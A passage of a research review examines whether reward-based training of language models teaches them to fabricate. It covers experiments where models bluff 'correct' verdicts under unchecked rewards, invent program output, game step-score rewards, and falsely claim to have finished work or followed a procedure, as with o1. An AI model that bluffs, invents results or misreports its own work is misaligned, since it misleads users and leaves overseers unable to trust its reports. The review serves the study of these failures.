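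To measure whether the model used its reasoning, the team cut each trace off at different points and made the model answer immediately. If the probability of its final answer hardly changed, the missing text had contributed little. By this measure, reasoning became less important during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 it ended up close to irrelevant. The team also removed the answer from each trace and gave the trace to a second model, GPT-4o-mini, with and without the original question. If the second model's answer with the question differed from its answer without it, the reasoning was not sufficient by itself. Sufficiency fell on 17 tasks.

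On the tasks where both scores ended low, a copy of the model trained to answer immediately did about as well, with an average difference in accuracy of about five percentage points. On the other tasks, reasoning raised accuracy by about 18 points. The model had apparently learned to solve the first group of tasks without relying on its written reasoning.

A false sentence in such a trace has little effect on the answer, and therefore little effect on the reward. This is the middle row of the table, where training neither encourages nor discourages the sentence on average. The experiment by Yu and colleagues shows that outcome reward can leave large parts of a trace without any pressure towards accuracy. They did not check whether the sentences were true, so the experiment does not show that false statements accumulated.

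These results are compatible with those of Wen, Liu and colleagues. The AIME requires long calculations, where a wrong step can lead to a wrong answer, while a small model can learn a shortcut for mirroring and cropping a matrix. Scores on both of Yu and colleagues' measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy increased by more than 50 points.

### Rewarding answers about missing pictures

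In *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested more directly what happens when a model earns reward for invented premises. They used geometry problems with diagrams, but withheld information so that the models couldn't answer without inventing something. They trained two Qwen2.5-VL models, which accept images as well as text, using GRPO and 2,100 problems. One version of the training used only blank images. Another used images from randomly chosen other problems. A third kept the right images but removed the conditions and questions from the text. In all three versions, a right answer earned the reward however the model had reached it.

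The table gives average accuracy on four tests of visual mathematics, with images and text intact.

| Training | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.72% | 50.89% |
| Normal problems | 44.74% | 53.52% |
| Blank images | 42.25% | 53.15% |
| Random images | 42.45% | 54.23% |
| Text removed | 42.34% | 53.51% |

Every version improved on its starting model, and the larger one did about as well with the wrong images as with the right ones. Zhang and colleagues explain that most traces based on an imaginary diagram lead to a wrong answer, so training discourages them. The few that succeed often contain sound reasoning from the text, which is worth reinforcing. That reasoning earns the reward, and the false description persists alongside it.

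Random rewards helped a related Qwen model a lot, so some of the improvement may not depend on the rewarded traces. The team did not test this by training a copy with random rewards. The 0.7-point lead for random images in the larger model is also too small to support a conclusion.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on blank images taught the models general reasoning rather than how to hallucinate pictures. When the team removed the images from the tests, the smaller model scored 25.45% after training on blank images and 26.12% after normal training. The larger model scored 31.54% after training on blank images and 30.68% after normal training.

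That conclusion goes further than the measurements, because accuracy does not show how often a model described a diagram that wasn't there. If nearly every trace in a group describes an imaginary diagram, $f$ is close to 1 and the reward barely encourages or discourages the habit. A model could invent diagrams as readily after training as before without any change in these scores. To measure the habit, the team would have had to count the invented diagrams or let the models report that the image was missing.

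### Li and Ng's case against outcome reward

Li and Ng (2025) make the strongest claim that outcome reward increases false statements, in *The Hallucination Dilemma*. They found that six reasoning models did much worse overall than their ordinary counterparts on three tests. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, HalluQA has 450 questions in Chinese, and HaluEval requires a model to pick the factually correct answer from two candidates.

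Only two of the six pairs, DeepSeek-V3 with R1 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with QwQ-32B, include a model that had itself gone through large-scale reinforcement learning. In the other four, the reasoning model was a smaller Qwen or Llama model that had learned by imitating R1's traces. Some of the largest declines are in this group. The table shows the percentage of truthful or correct answers for three of the pairs, and for GPT-4o and o1, which Li and Ng tested but did not count among the six.

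| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Training of the reasoning model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | Imitation and reinforcement learning | 53.0 → 45.2 | 70.6 → 51.8 | 59.1 → 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Imitation | 36.7 → 6.9 | 38.4 → 11.6 | 32.0 → 3.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Imitation | 26.4 → 8.8 | 36.7 → 14.6 | 12.2 → 4.6 |
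| GPT-4o → o1 | Large-scale reinforcement learning | 59.0 → 62.4 | 62.6 → 70.2 | 53.1 → 56.0 |

OpenAI's reasoning model did better than its ordinary model on all three tests. This does not rule out reinforcement learning as a cause of fabrication, since the two models may differ in many other ways. But the same objection applies to the comparison between DeepSeek's two models.

Some of the HaluEval scores must reflect something besides knowledge. Random guessing would choose the right candidate half the time, but R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was right on only 11.6% of questions. Either the model systematically chose the wrong candidate or, more likely, it often failed to give an answer that the grading software could read. Li and Ng list incomplete outputs among their error types, and counting these as hallucinations would exaggerate how often the model states something false.

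Li and Ng read R1's responses to 200 HaluEval questions that DeepSeek-V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not. Mistaken reasoning steps were the most common cause of R1's errors. The next most common was correct reasoning followed by a wrong final answer, and then cases where R1 reached the right answer but abandoned it after further reasoning. Li and Ng suspected that outcome reward was responsible because it ignores the intermediate steps.

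The sample can't test that suspicion. Choosing only questions that V3 got right and R1 got wrong guarantees that R1 looks worse, and leaves out any question where reasoning helped R1 reach the right answer. A model that writes out its reasoning will also tend to have a wrong step before a wrong answer, whatever reward it was trained on. Comparing R1's errors with those of a model trained on step-by-step rewards would have been more informative.

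### Three theorems about binary reward

Li and Ng also offer mathematical reasons why a 0/1 reward should cause hallucination. They start with the variance of the policy gradient, the estimate that tells the training software which way to adjust the model's parameters. If the model answers correctly with probability $p$, the variance is proportional to

$$p(1-p)$$

Li and Ng describe the gradient variance as extremely high when $p$ is small, but $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 0.5$, where it equals 0.25, and is only 0.0099 at $p = 0.01$. The variance does grow relative to the square of the average gradient, and their proof makes this comparison with the average. The ratio is $(1-p)/p$, which is 1 at $p = 0.5$ and 99 at $p = 0.01$. When correct answers are rare, the model usually learns nothing and occasionally gets a large update. This makes training unstable, but noise by itself does not favour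 false statements over true ones.

Another theorem concerns entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over different outputs. Li and Ng argue that a model has to keep its entropy above some minimum so that it continues to try new answers, and that this variety increases the risk of hallucination. However, the proof assumes this minimum by requiring every unexplored output to keep at least a small probability $\epsilon$, which makes entropy greater than zero. The reward does not enforce that requirement, since the expected reward is highest when all the probability is on correct answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites work in which lowering entropy, without any verifier, substantially improved reasoning. High entropy also does not necessarily mean false answers, because a model could spread its probability over ten ways of phrasing the same true answer.

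The remaining theorem is about a model that is certain of a wrong answer. Because the model always gives that answer, every reward is 0, the gradient is zero, and training cannot correct it. This result matters, but it does not show that training leads a model into that state. Li and Ng's proof describes the state as a local minimum of the expected reward, so any small move towards a correct answer would raise the reward. Training has trouble finding such a move because a model that is nearly certain of a wrong answer rarely samples the right one.

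The theorems therefore better explain why outcome reward may fail to remove a falsehood than why it would create one. A confident error from pretraining can persist because no sampled answer receives a higher reward.

### Adding a penalty for false steps

Scoring the reasoning itself predates today's reasoning models. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues compared process-based and outcome-based training in 2022, and *Let's Verify Step by Step* presented a reward model trained on human ratings of individual steps in 2023. Both used mathematics, where a person can judge whether a step is valid. Li and Ng adapted the approach to facts with Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO).

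FSPO splits a trace into sentences and compares each one with passages from Wikipedia. A checking model gives a sentence 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. The total reward is

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_{\text{factuality}}(z_j)$$

where $R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and $z_1, \ldots, z_N$ are the sentences. A correct answer after nothing but contradicted sentences earns 0, while a wrong answer after nothing but supported ones earns 1.

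The method then changes the credit given to individual sentences within a trace. In a successful trace with an advantage of +1.2, supported and neutral sentences keep that value, but a contradicted sentence gets −1.2. In a failed trace with an advantage of −0.8, a supported sentence gets +0.8.

Li and Ng used FSPO to train three models on about 8,500 mathematics problems and 2,000 factual questions with passages attached. The mathematics problems had only the ordinary answer reward. The arrows show results before and after training.

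| Starting model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 38.2 → 58.4 | 48.0 → 83.0 | 39.5 → 52.0 | 35.7 → 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 → 54.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 32.0 → 50.0 | 51.6 → 74.7 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 → 41.1 | 36.7 → 67.1 | 12.2 → 42.0 | 33.1 → 68.3 |

These gains combine the effect of the factuality reward with everything else the models learned, including how to put an answer in the required tags. Li and Ng isolated the reward's effect for the Qwen base model by comparing FSPO with plain GRPO on the same data. Their training curves show FSPO ahead on both MATH-500 and HaluEval, and its reasoning scored higher for factuality at about the same length. FSPO also beat a version that added the factuality score to the reward but did not change the credit for individual sentences. Adding factual questions to the training data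 improved HaluEval accuracy up to 2,000 questions, but the results with 4,000 and 8,000 were mediocre.

The comparison between FSPO and plain GRPO is the best evidence here that penalising false steps reduces them. It supports the claim that false statements persist when nothing penalises them, because the same model trained on the same questions wrote less factual reasoning when nothing checked the sentences. It does not show whether plain GRPO made the reasoning less factual than it was before training.

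FSPO also misses an important kind of fabrication, false claims about what the model did. "I looked this up in two encyclopaedias" would usually count as neutral, because a Wikipedia passage neither supports nor contradicts it, so in a successful trace the sentence keeps its full positive advantage. A checker would need a record of the model's actions to catch it.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, reward models using a "reasoning score" that does not measure truth. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and researchers can convert any layer's state into a prediction of the next token. The score measures how much the predictions of later layers differ from the final layer's prediction. They interpret a low score as shallow pattern-matching and a very high one as overthinking. In altered arithmetic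 problems, steps that a model had based on an irrelevant remark did have lower scores.

Their training method, GRPO-R, adds this score to the reward for each step but ignores scores above a threshold. The team trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters each on 2,000 mathematics problems and compared GRPO-R with plain GRPO. A distilled DeepSeek model improved from 77.0% to 78.8% on MATH-500 and from 35.9% to 41.4% on the hardest part of the science test GPQA. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct improved from 48.0% to 49.0% on MATH-500 and stayed at 24.7% on the same part of GPQA. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the gains amounted to one extra problem for the DeepSeek model and three for Qwen.

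Sun and colleagues present this as a reduction in hallucination, but the comparison measures correct final answers, not false steps. GRPO-R's reward uses potential-based shaping, in which the additions cancel out over a complete trace, so the optimal behaviour is the same as under the original reward. GRPO-R can redirect credit between steps during training, but it doesn't lower the total reward for a trace that contains a false step and ends correctly.

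Yu and colleagues' two measures can also serve as step-sensitive rewards. Adding either one to the outcome reward made traces both more important to the answer and more sufficient, with about the same final accuracy. Imitating as few as 64 worked explanations from o3-mini before reinforcement learning had a similar effect on eight tasks where both scores had been near zero. Neither change penalises falsehood directly, but if the answer depends on the reasoning, a false step is more likely to make the answer wrong, so the outcome reward can penalise some false steps indirectly.

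Process scores carry their own risk, because a model can learn to score well without reasoning better. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) describes a method that samples several answers per question and uses a step-scoring model to choose which four to train on. Choosing from more answers gives the step scores more influence. As the number of answers grew, average accuracy on five tests rose and then fell, which the paper attributes partly to reward hacking. The decline came later when the step scores affected only the choice among correct answers.

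Some developers deliberately do not grade reasoning traces, because penalising a model for what it writes there might teach it to hide its reasoning. The traces would then be less useful for understanding what the model is doing.

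## When does a grader that cannot check a claim teach bluffing?

A false claim becomes more common during training if it earns more reward than the honest alternative. This can happen when a grader can check the honest answer but rewards the false one without checking it. In the preprint that contains their rule for abstention, Bottman and Oblomkov trained several small models under such rewards. They varied the size of the rewards to find the point at which a model switches from answering honestly to bluffing.

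### A claim that always pays

In their programming task, the model reads a Python function and a description of what it should do, then says whether the function is correct. It can answer BUGGY and give a counterexample, an input on which the function fails. A grader can confirm this by running the function on that input. The model can also answer CORRECT, which tests cannot confirm, because a function that passes them may still fail on other inputs. A grader that relies on tests will therefore accept CORRECT for any faulty function whose fault the tests miss.

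For example, one function should return the $n$th term of an arithmetic progression. The working version adds $n-1$ steps to the first term, and the faulty version adds $n-2$. With a first term of 1, a step of 2 and $n = 5$, the function should return 9, but the faulty version returns 7, so this input is a valid counterexample.

The reward is $r$ for a valid counterexample, 0 for an invalid one, and $b$ for CORRECT, whether or not the function works. Answering CORRECT about a faulty function is therefore a bluff that always receives $b$. The researchers had made the faults by altering working programs, so they could have caught every bluff by running tests they had set aside. They deliberately left out that check so that each faulty program would stand in for one whose fault the tests miss.

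### The break-even point

Let $p$ be the chance that the model's counterexample works. On a faulty program, a bluff earns $b$ for certain, while an attempt at a counterexample earns $pr$ on average. Suppose the model answers eight times, with four bluffs and four attempts, and three of the attempts succeed. If a bluff pays 0.3, the advantages under two values of $r$ are:

| Answer | Number in group | Advantage if $r = 0.3$ | Advantage if $r = 0.5$ |
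|---|---|---|---|
| CORRECT (bluff) | 4 | +0.0375 | −0.0375 |
| BUGGY, valid counterexample | 3 | +0.0375 | +0.1625 |
| BUGGY, invalid counterexample | 1 | −0.2625 | −0.3375 |

When $r$ is 0.3, the bluffs have a total advantage of +0.15 and the attempts −0.15, so the update favours bluffing. When $r$ is 0.5, the totals swap. In general, if $k$ of $n$ answers are bluffs, the expected advantages are

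$$A_{\text{bluff}} = \frac{n-k}{n}(b - pr) \qquad A_{\text{attempt}} = \frac{k}{n}(pr - b)$$

The group's composition changes their size but not their sign, which depends only on whether $pr$ is larger than $b$. This gives the baseline prediction:

$$\text{honesty survives} \iff \frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

The rule resembles the guessing threshold, except that the guaranteed reward goes to the false claim instead of to "I don't know". Under ordinary 0/1 grading, if a verified fault and an unverified all-clear both earn 1, the ratio equals $p$, which can never exceed 1. Bluffing then earns more reward on average unless the model's counterexamples always work.

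The calculation leaves out standard GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which gives more weight to groups whose rewards are close together. When $r$ is only slightly larger than $b$, a group in which every attempt succeeds has a small spread and so pushes training strongly towards honesty. For one of their models, Bottman and Oblomkov calculated that the division would lower the break-even ratio from about 1 to 0.77, but they did not train any models with it.

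### Seven tests of the rule

The researchers tested the rule in seven conditions. Two used the programming task with different models, and one rewarded abstention on grade-school mathematics. The other four used a logic task in which the model reads facts and rules and says whether a goal follows from them. The model can answer DERIVABLE with a proof, or UNDERIVABLE with a list of everything that does follow.

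A program can check both kinds of answer in the logic task, but DERIVABLE still received a reward of 0.6 without a valid proof, so it had the same role as CORRECT. When the researchers rewarded only answers with valid support, the models gave the honest answer on 90–99.5% of underivable goals throughout training. The bluffing in this task therefore came from rewarding unsupported claims.

Honesty in the programming and logic tasks is the share of faulty programs or underivable goals that the model reports as such. A run survived if its final honesty was at least 60% and collapsed if it was at most 20%. The table shows the ratios $pr/b$ closest to the switch between collapse and survival, with $p$ measured before reinforcement learning.

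| Condition | $p$ | Every run collapsed at | Every run survived at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, proofs two levels deep | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The same, after practice with full checking | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, proofs three levels deep | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same, after practice with full checking | 0.77 | No collapse | 1.07 |
| Programming, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
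| Programming, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Abstention, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse. At a ratio of 0.95, the Qwen coder went from reporting 66% of faulty programs to reporting none within 20 steps. But most entries in the last two columns are based on one run each, and the gap between the columns is wide for programming, so the experiments support the rule but don't locate the threshold precisely.

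In the abstention condition, the unchecked claim is "I don't know", and a bluff is a false claim of ignorance. A correct answer earned 1, abstaining earned 0 and an error incurred a penalty. Under the rule, answering and abstaining break even when the penalty is $p/(1-p)$, or about 2.34 for this model. With four times that penalty, the model in both runs ended up abstaining on at least 99% of new problems, including every one it had solved in all eight attempts before training. With a penalty only 25% above break-even, the model still answered 94% of them. The rule wrongly predicts a collapse into abstention there too, because it treats $p$ as fixed.

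### Honesty can recover

Training raises $p$ if valid counterexamples earn more than invalid ones, because the model gets better at producing them. But while $p$ is below $b/r$, each mixed group also makes attempts rarer. Honesty recovers if $p$ rises above $b/r$ while attempts are still common. If attempts disappear first, the model has none left to learn from and the collapse is permanent.

On the two-level logic task, honesty fell at first in all four runs at a ratio of 0.95, reaching 6% in one of them, and then recovered to between 68% and 85% after 160 steps. By then $p$ had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted the ratio above 1. Attempting only easy problems could also have raised the model's success rate, but this accounted for about 1 percentage point of a 12-point rise in training.

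To test whether the checking mattered, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced it with random rewards. In these runs, an honest answer received $r$ with a fixed probability equal to the model's starting $p$, whether or not the supporting list was correct. The average reward was at first the same as with checking, but getting better at the task did not increase it.

Nine pairs of runs had ratios below 1, each pairing a run with checking and a random-pay run. Of the nine runs with checking, five survived, two ended undecided and two collapsed. All nine random-pay runs collapsed. If checking had no effect on survival, a difference this large would occur by chance about 1.5% of the time. All five survivors came from the two-level model at ratios of 0.93 and 0.95, so checking preserved honesty only when the payments were already close to break-even.

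The random-reward runs also stayed honest above the threshold, at ratios of 1.07 and 3. At those ratios, an honest answer already gets more reward on average than a bluff, so checking isn't needed to keep a model honest.

The team also built a mathematical model of the race, with constants fitted to other runs, and used it to forecast the results of the three-level task at 0.92. The forecast, recorded before those runs had finished, was that each run with checking had a 4–13% chance of recovering within 160 steps and that every random-reward run would collapse. None of the three runs with checking recovered, though they ended at 20–47% honesty, and all three random-reward runs fell to nearly zero honesty. Six runs are a small test, but few explanations of fabrication have produced predictions that could be proved wrong in this way.

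### The pull from correct programs

Half the programs in the programming task work properly. On these, CORRECT is the right answer and BUGGY earns nothing, so training makes CORRECT more likely. Because the model uses the same parameters for every program, it also becomes more likely to say CORRECT about faulty ones. Bottman and Oblomkov derive a stricter condition for honesty to increase at a given step:

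$$\frac{\tilde{p}\,r}{b} > 1 + \kappa$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is the success rate of counterexamples, with more weight on the programs about which the model still gives both answers, and $\kappa$ is the pull from the correct programs. In the programming task,

$$\kappa = s\,\frac{W_{\text{correct}}}{W_{\text{faulty}}}$$

Each $W$ is the sum of $h(1-h)$ over the programs of one kind, where $h$ is the model's chance of answering BUGGY. A program that gets each answer half the time contributes 0.25, and one that always gets the same answer contributes 0. The factor $s$ compares how much an update on a correct program changes the model's answer for a faulty program with how much an update on another faulty program changes it.

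For the Qwen coder, $s$ was 0.89 and the ratio of the two sums was 1.04, so $\kappa$ was about 0.92. In terms of the ordinary success rate $p$, the payoff ratio had to be about 2.1 for honesty to rise from the first step. As the model settles on CORRECT for the working programs, $W_{\text{correct}}$ shrinks, the pull weakens, and the requirement falls back towards 1.

A run with a ratio between 1 and 2.1 should therefore become less honest before it improves, and it did. At 1.25, the share of faulty programs that the coder reported fell from 66% to 26% in ten steps and to 0% by step 30, then rose to 39% by step 100. A developer who looked only at step 30 would see a model that bluffs about every fault and would miss that the same reward later restores some honesty.

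Removing the correct programs from training also prevented the early drop. In a single run at the same ratio, the coder reported 92% of faulty programs after ten steps. But by step 30, it was also calling every working program faulty.

These results suggest starting training with a generous reward for honest answers and then cutting it. On the three-level logic task, the researchers first rewarded only verified answers, then switched to a reward at which the original model had a ratio of 0.92. In all three runs, the model trained this way stayed at least 67% honest and ended at 78–82%, compared with 20–47% for models trained with the second reward from the start. The first stage both raised $p$ and weakened the pull towards bluffing, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

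### Paying too much for honesty

Making $r$ very large rewards honest reports more, but it also creates the opposite problem. Because parameters are shared, a large reward for finding faults makes BUGGY more likely on all programs, including those that work. Bottman and Oblomkov calculated that this effect would start to dominate at a ratio of about 2.2.

At a ratio of 2, both models called about as many working programs correct after training as before. At a ratio of 3, the share of working programs they called correct fell from 80% to 45% for the Qwen coder and from 74% to 52% for Phi. Both models still reported most of the faulty programs (93% and 87%).

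Each false BUGGY comes with a counterexample that cannot work, so the model is inventing a fault. This earns no reward on any working program, but it becomes more common because answering BUGGY earns a high reward on other programs. Calculations that compare answers to a single question, such as those for false statements in a reasoning trace, leave out this effect.

### What the collapsed models still represent

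After reinforcement learning, ten collapsed models from the two-level task called nearly every goal derivable. To test whether they had lost the ability to tell derivable goals from underivable ones, the researchers used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. They trained the probe on this distinction before reinforcement learning, then applied it unchanged to the collapsed models. Given one goal of each kind, it still ranked them correctly 92–99% of the time.

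The models therefore still had the information needed for an honest answer after training, which is why Bottman and Oblomkov call the collapse bluffing and not confusion. It is less clear that the models internally represented the right answer. The probe's scores still distinguished derivable from underivable goals, but the scores for underivable goals had shifted so far that, with its original cutoff, the probe also classified 55–98% of them as derivable.

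These experiments are the clearest controlled evidence that a reward can teach bluffing, but the setting is narrow. The models had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters and trained for 30 to 200 steps, and every programming run used a single random seed. The researchers designed the reward to be exploitable. The models chose between prescribed answers, so a collapse consisted of false verdicts, not invented searches or program runs. A grader that cannot check a coding agent's report that its work is finished could create the same incentive, but the preprint contains no test of this.

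### Errors that slow training and errors that redirect it

Most verifiers make mistakes that nobody planned. They accept some wrong answers (false positives) and reject some right ones (false negatives). Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed what happens when these mistakes are random. They use Youden's index, which is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts minus the share of incorrect answers that it accepts:

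$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

Under GRPO, the average advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of an incorrect one by $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct programs and 40% of incorrect ones has $J = 0.9 - 0.4 = 0.5$, so training still shifts the model towards correct programs, but more slowly than with a perfect verifier. When $J$ is negative, training shifts the model towards incorrect programs. Rad and colleagues added artificial noise to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learning to write Python, and its accuracy on new problems rose when $J$ was positive and fell when $J$ was negative.

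Claiming that a faulty program is correct earns a model more reward on average than attempting a counterexample, because the grader accepts every such bluff but only some of the attempts. A grader can therefore be right about most programs and still teach the model to bluff on those where one particular false answer always passes.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested such patterns by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo3 on long decimal sums. With an accurate verifier, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. Random verifier errors slowed training but had little effect on the final accuracy. Systematically rejecting correct answers in a common format had a similar effect, because the models learned to use another format.

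Verifiers that systematically accepted wrong answers did more lasting damage. In one version, the verifier accepted any answer close enough to the right one. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly everything, which left the models little to learn from, and accuracy levelled off early. In another, the verifier accepted any response that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models put it at the start of mostly correct working and accuracy again levelled off, but when it was "python", accuracy fell to nearly zero.

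In the collapse with "python", the models wrote Python-like code followed by invented output containing an arbitrary number, rather than just adding the word to their usual working. In an example from the paper, the model wrote a script to calculate 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which equals 79.637. It then showed an output of about −33.054 and gave that as its answer.

This is a controlled case of a reward leading to fabricated program output, although the grader rewarded the word and not the fabrication. Along with the word, the model picked up a habit of writing code and making up its output. Egashira and colleagues describe this from reading the responses and did not report how often it happened. A grader that checked the number would have discouraged the habit, because the invented results were usually wrong.

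To explain why some patterns do more harm than others, the team measured what it calls conditional advantage. This is the average advantage that responses containing the pattern would have under an accurate verifier:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

where $S_t$ is the set of responses containing pattern $t$ and $A^*$ is the advantage based on true correctness. Common patterns with a negative value tended to cause collapse, because rewarding them reinforced bad working. Patterns with a positive value tended to make accuracy level off. Rare patterns with a negative value usually died out before they could do harm.

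The verifier's initial error rate poorly predicted the outcome of training. When the researchers stopped accepting near misses on one side of the right answer, the verifier made fewer errors, but the models ended up less accurate. Using a perfect verifier on one step in ten largely repaired the training runs that had levelled off, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on one step in two.

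A developer may not notice any of this from the reward. If $P$ is the share of answers that the verifier accepts and $q$ the share of those that are wrong, the model is truly correct $P(1-q)$ of the time. Suppose acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while the wrong share of accepted answers rises from 20% to 40%. Reward goes up, but true accuracy falls from 40% to 36%. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that this happens whenever

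$$P\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dP}{dt}$$

that is, when the loss from a worse mix of accepted answers outweighs the gain from having more of them. They also report a language-model experiment in which reward rose while correctness fell.

Moya and colleagues also prove that no monitor restricted to the training record can detect the problem, because the prompts, responses, scores and parameter updates would be the same whether the accepted answers were right or wrong. Detecting it requires independent information about correctness, for example from an audit of a sample of accepted answers. The probe for derivable goals is consistent with this result, because the researchers had trained it with the true answers.

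### New falsehoods or old ones?

If a reward merely preserves falsehoods that a model already produced, earlier training is mostly to blame. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) cites conflicting evidence on whether this is what happens. In one comparison of leaky and stricter test suites, the wrong programs written by the trained model seemed to be ones that the starting model already wrote. Other cited work found that reinforcement learning amplified cheating that the starting model showed only a trace of.

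There is a theoretical reason to expect a trained model to inherit the starting model's relative preferences among accepted answers. Developers often add a KL penalty for moving too far from the starting model. At the exact optimum of reward minus this penalty, the probabilities of all accepted answers to a question grow by the same factor. If the starting model gave the right answer 30% of the time and an accepted wrong one 10% of the time, their ratio stays at three to one however common both become.

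Real training updates shared parameters in small steps, and it can depart from this optimum in either direction. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with a network of about 100,000 parameters that learned 64 single-digit multiplications. For each multiplication, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. They varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer while keeping the number of accepted errors constant.

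Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of the rewarded answers were wrong. When each wrong answer was accepted for only one question, the share fell to 2.5%, because the other 63 questions penalised that answer. When all the questions accepted the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16%, but runs varied too much for this to be a clear increase. Under GRPO with groups of eight answers, however, the share rose by 66 percentage points. When every question had its own copy of the network, the result no longer depended on whether the questions accepted the same wrong answer.

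Whether wrong answers became more or less common also depended on the learning rate. At the two highest rates the researchers tried with their main optimiser, even the wrong answers accepted for a single question became more common. The researchers had planted the wrong answers in the network's earlier training, so the experiment tests whether existing errors grow, not where they come from.

The two-level model already bluffed in the logic task before reinforcement learning, but rarely. When it answered 1,000 underivable training problems 16 times each, it bluffed at least once on only 61 of them. After reinforcement learning at low payoff ratios, it bluffed on essentially all of the test problems. GRPO can only reinforce answers that the model samples, so strictly speaking it amplified a rare behaviour rather than creating a new one.

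The results of Li and colleagues suggest that a developer should first fix any wrong answer that the verifier accepts for every question. They compared two repairs that removed the same number of accepted errors from the verifier. One removed a wrong answer of this shared kind, and the other removed scattered wrong answers. True accuracy ended at 98.7% after the first repair and 90.9% after the second, and the gap grew to 38 points at a higher learning rate. CORRECT resembles a shared error because the grader accepts it for every program. A sentence such as "I checked this by running the code" might also resemble one if no grader compares it with a record of what the model ran. However, Li and colleagues have not tested their explanation on a language model.

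## Do false reports of finished work come from rewarding apparent success?

An agent asked to review a set of files can open only half of them and still write a report that looks complete. If training rewards that appearance, a false claim to have finished may receive as much reward as finished work, much as a false verdict did in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments. Several researchers suspect this has happened in the training of commercial coding agents, but most of their evidence comes from already trained models whose training rewards are secret.

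### Two versions of the hypothesis

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, describe two ways reward could produce overclaims. One is specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the grader without doing what the developer wanted. The grader rewards a convincing summary without being able to tell whether the work was done. A report that admits a gap may score lower, in which case training penalises the admission.

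The other explanation is goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that fits its training tasks but not later ones. If the training tasks are so easy that the model always finishes them, it never writes a false report for the grader to reward. But the rewards also don't favour the goal of finishing the work over the goal of reporting it as finished, because the model always does both. The difference appears only when a user sets a longer or duller job, which a model with the second goal may report as finished when it isn't.

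A small example shows why the two versions need different remedies. Suppose a model attempts a long task eight times, and a grader gives 1 for finished work and 0.5 for an honest admission that the work is incomplete. A grader that reads only the final report also gives 1 for a false claim, while one that checks the record of the model's actions gives it 0. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are:

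| Attempt | Number in group | Grader reads only the report | Grader checks the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes and says so | 2 | +0.125 | +0.625 |
| Stops early and claims to have finished | 4 | +0.125 | −0.375 |
| Stops early and admits it | 2 | −0.375 | +0.125 |

Checking the record should therefore discourage specification gaming. It has no effect on an easy task that all eight attempts finish, because every advantage is then 0 under either grader. To prevent goal misgeneralisation, the developer also has to include tasks that the model sometimes fails to finish.

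A grader may also ignore the report and only run tests on the code. A false report then has no effect on the reward, so on average training would neither create nor remove a tendency to overclaim.

### From o1 to "apparent success"

The idea that rewarding apparent success leads to false reports dates from 2024, when commentators tried to explain the made-up links in o1-preview's brownie recipe. Some suggested that OpenAI had trained the model to give plausible answers, so a believable link received more reward than an admission that it had none. One of them asked o1 to prove a claim and then its opposite, and got a "proof" of each. Another commentator objected that language models remember many real web addresses, so a model that cannot open a page may still treat its links as genuine.

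Halstead and Westover proposed a more specific mechanism, based on deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI used to train its o-series models. The model first imitates examples of reasoning about OpenAI's written rules. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which a reward model scores its answers without access to its reasoning. If a user demands a particular procedure, the reward model cannot check whether the model followed it. Falsely claiming to have followed the procedure should then score higher than admitting otherwise, provided the answer itself looks right.

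To test this, they asked models to carry out a Python function step by step, without running it, and then say whether they had skipped anything. The function finds the prime factors of 6,340,427, which is 1,861 × 3,407, so a model that follows every step must try 1,860 divisors before it finds one that works. Three of the five prompts wrongly hinted that the number was prime. The table gives the number of responses out of about 30 per prompt. In the remaining responses, the model made no claim about the procedure or a rate limit stopped the run.

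| Hint that the number is prime | o1-preview: admitted skipping | o1-preview: false claim | o1: admitted skipping | o1: false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 19 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Strong, question reworded | 19 | 9 | 0 | 30 |
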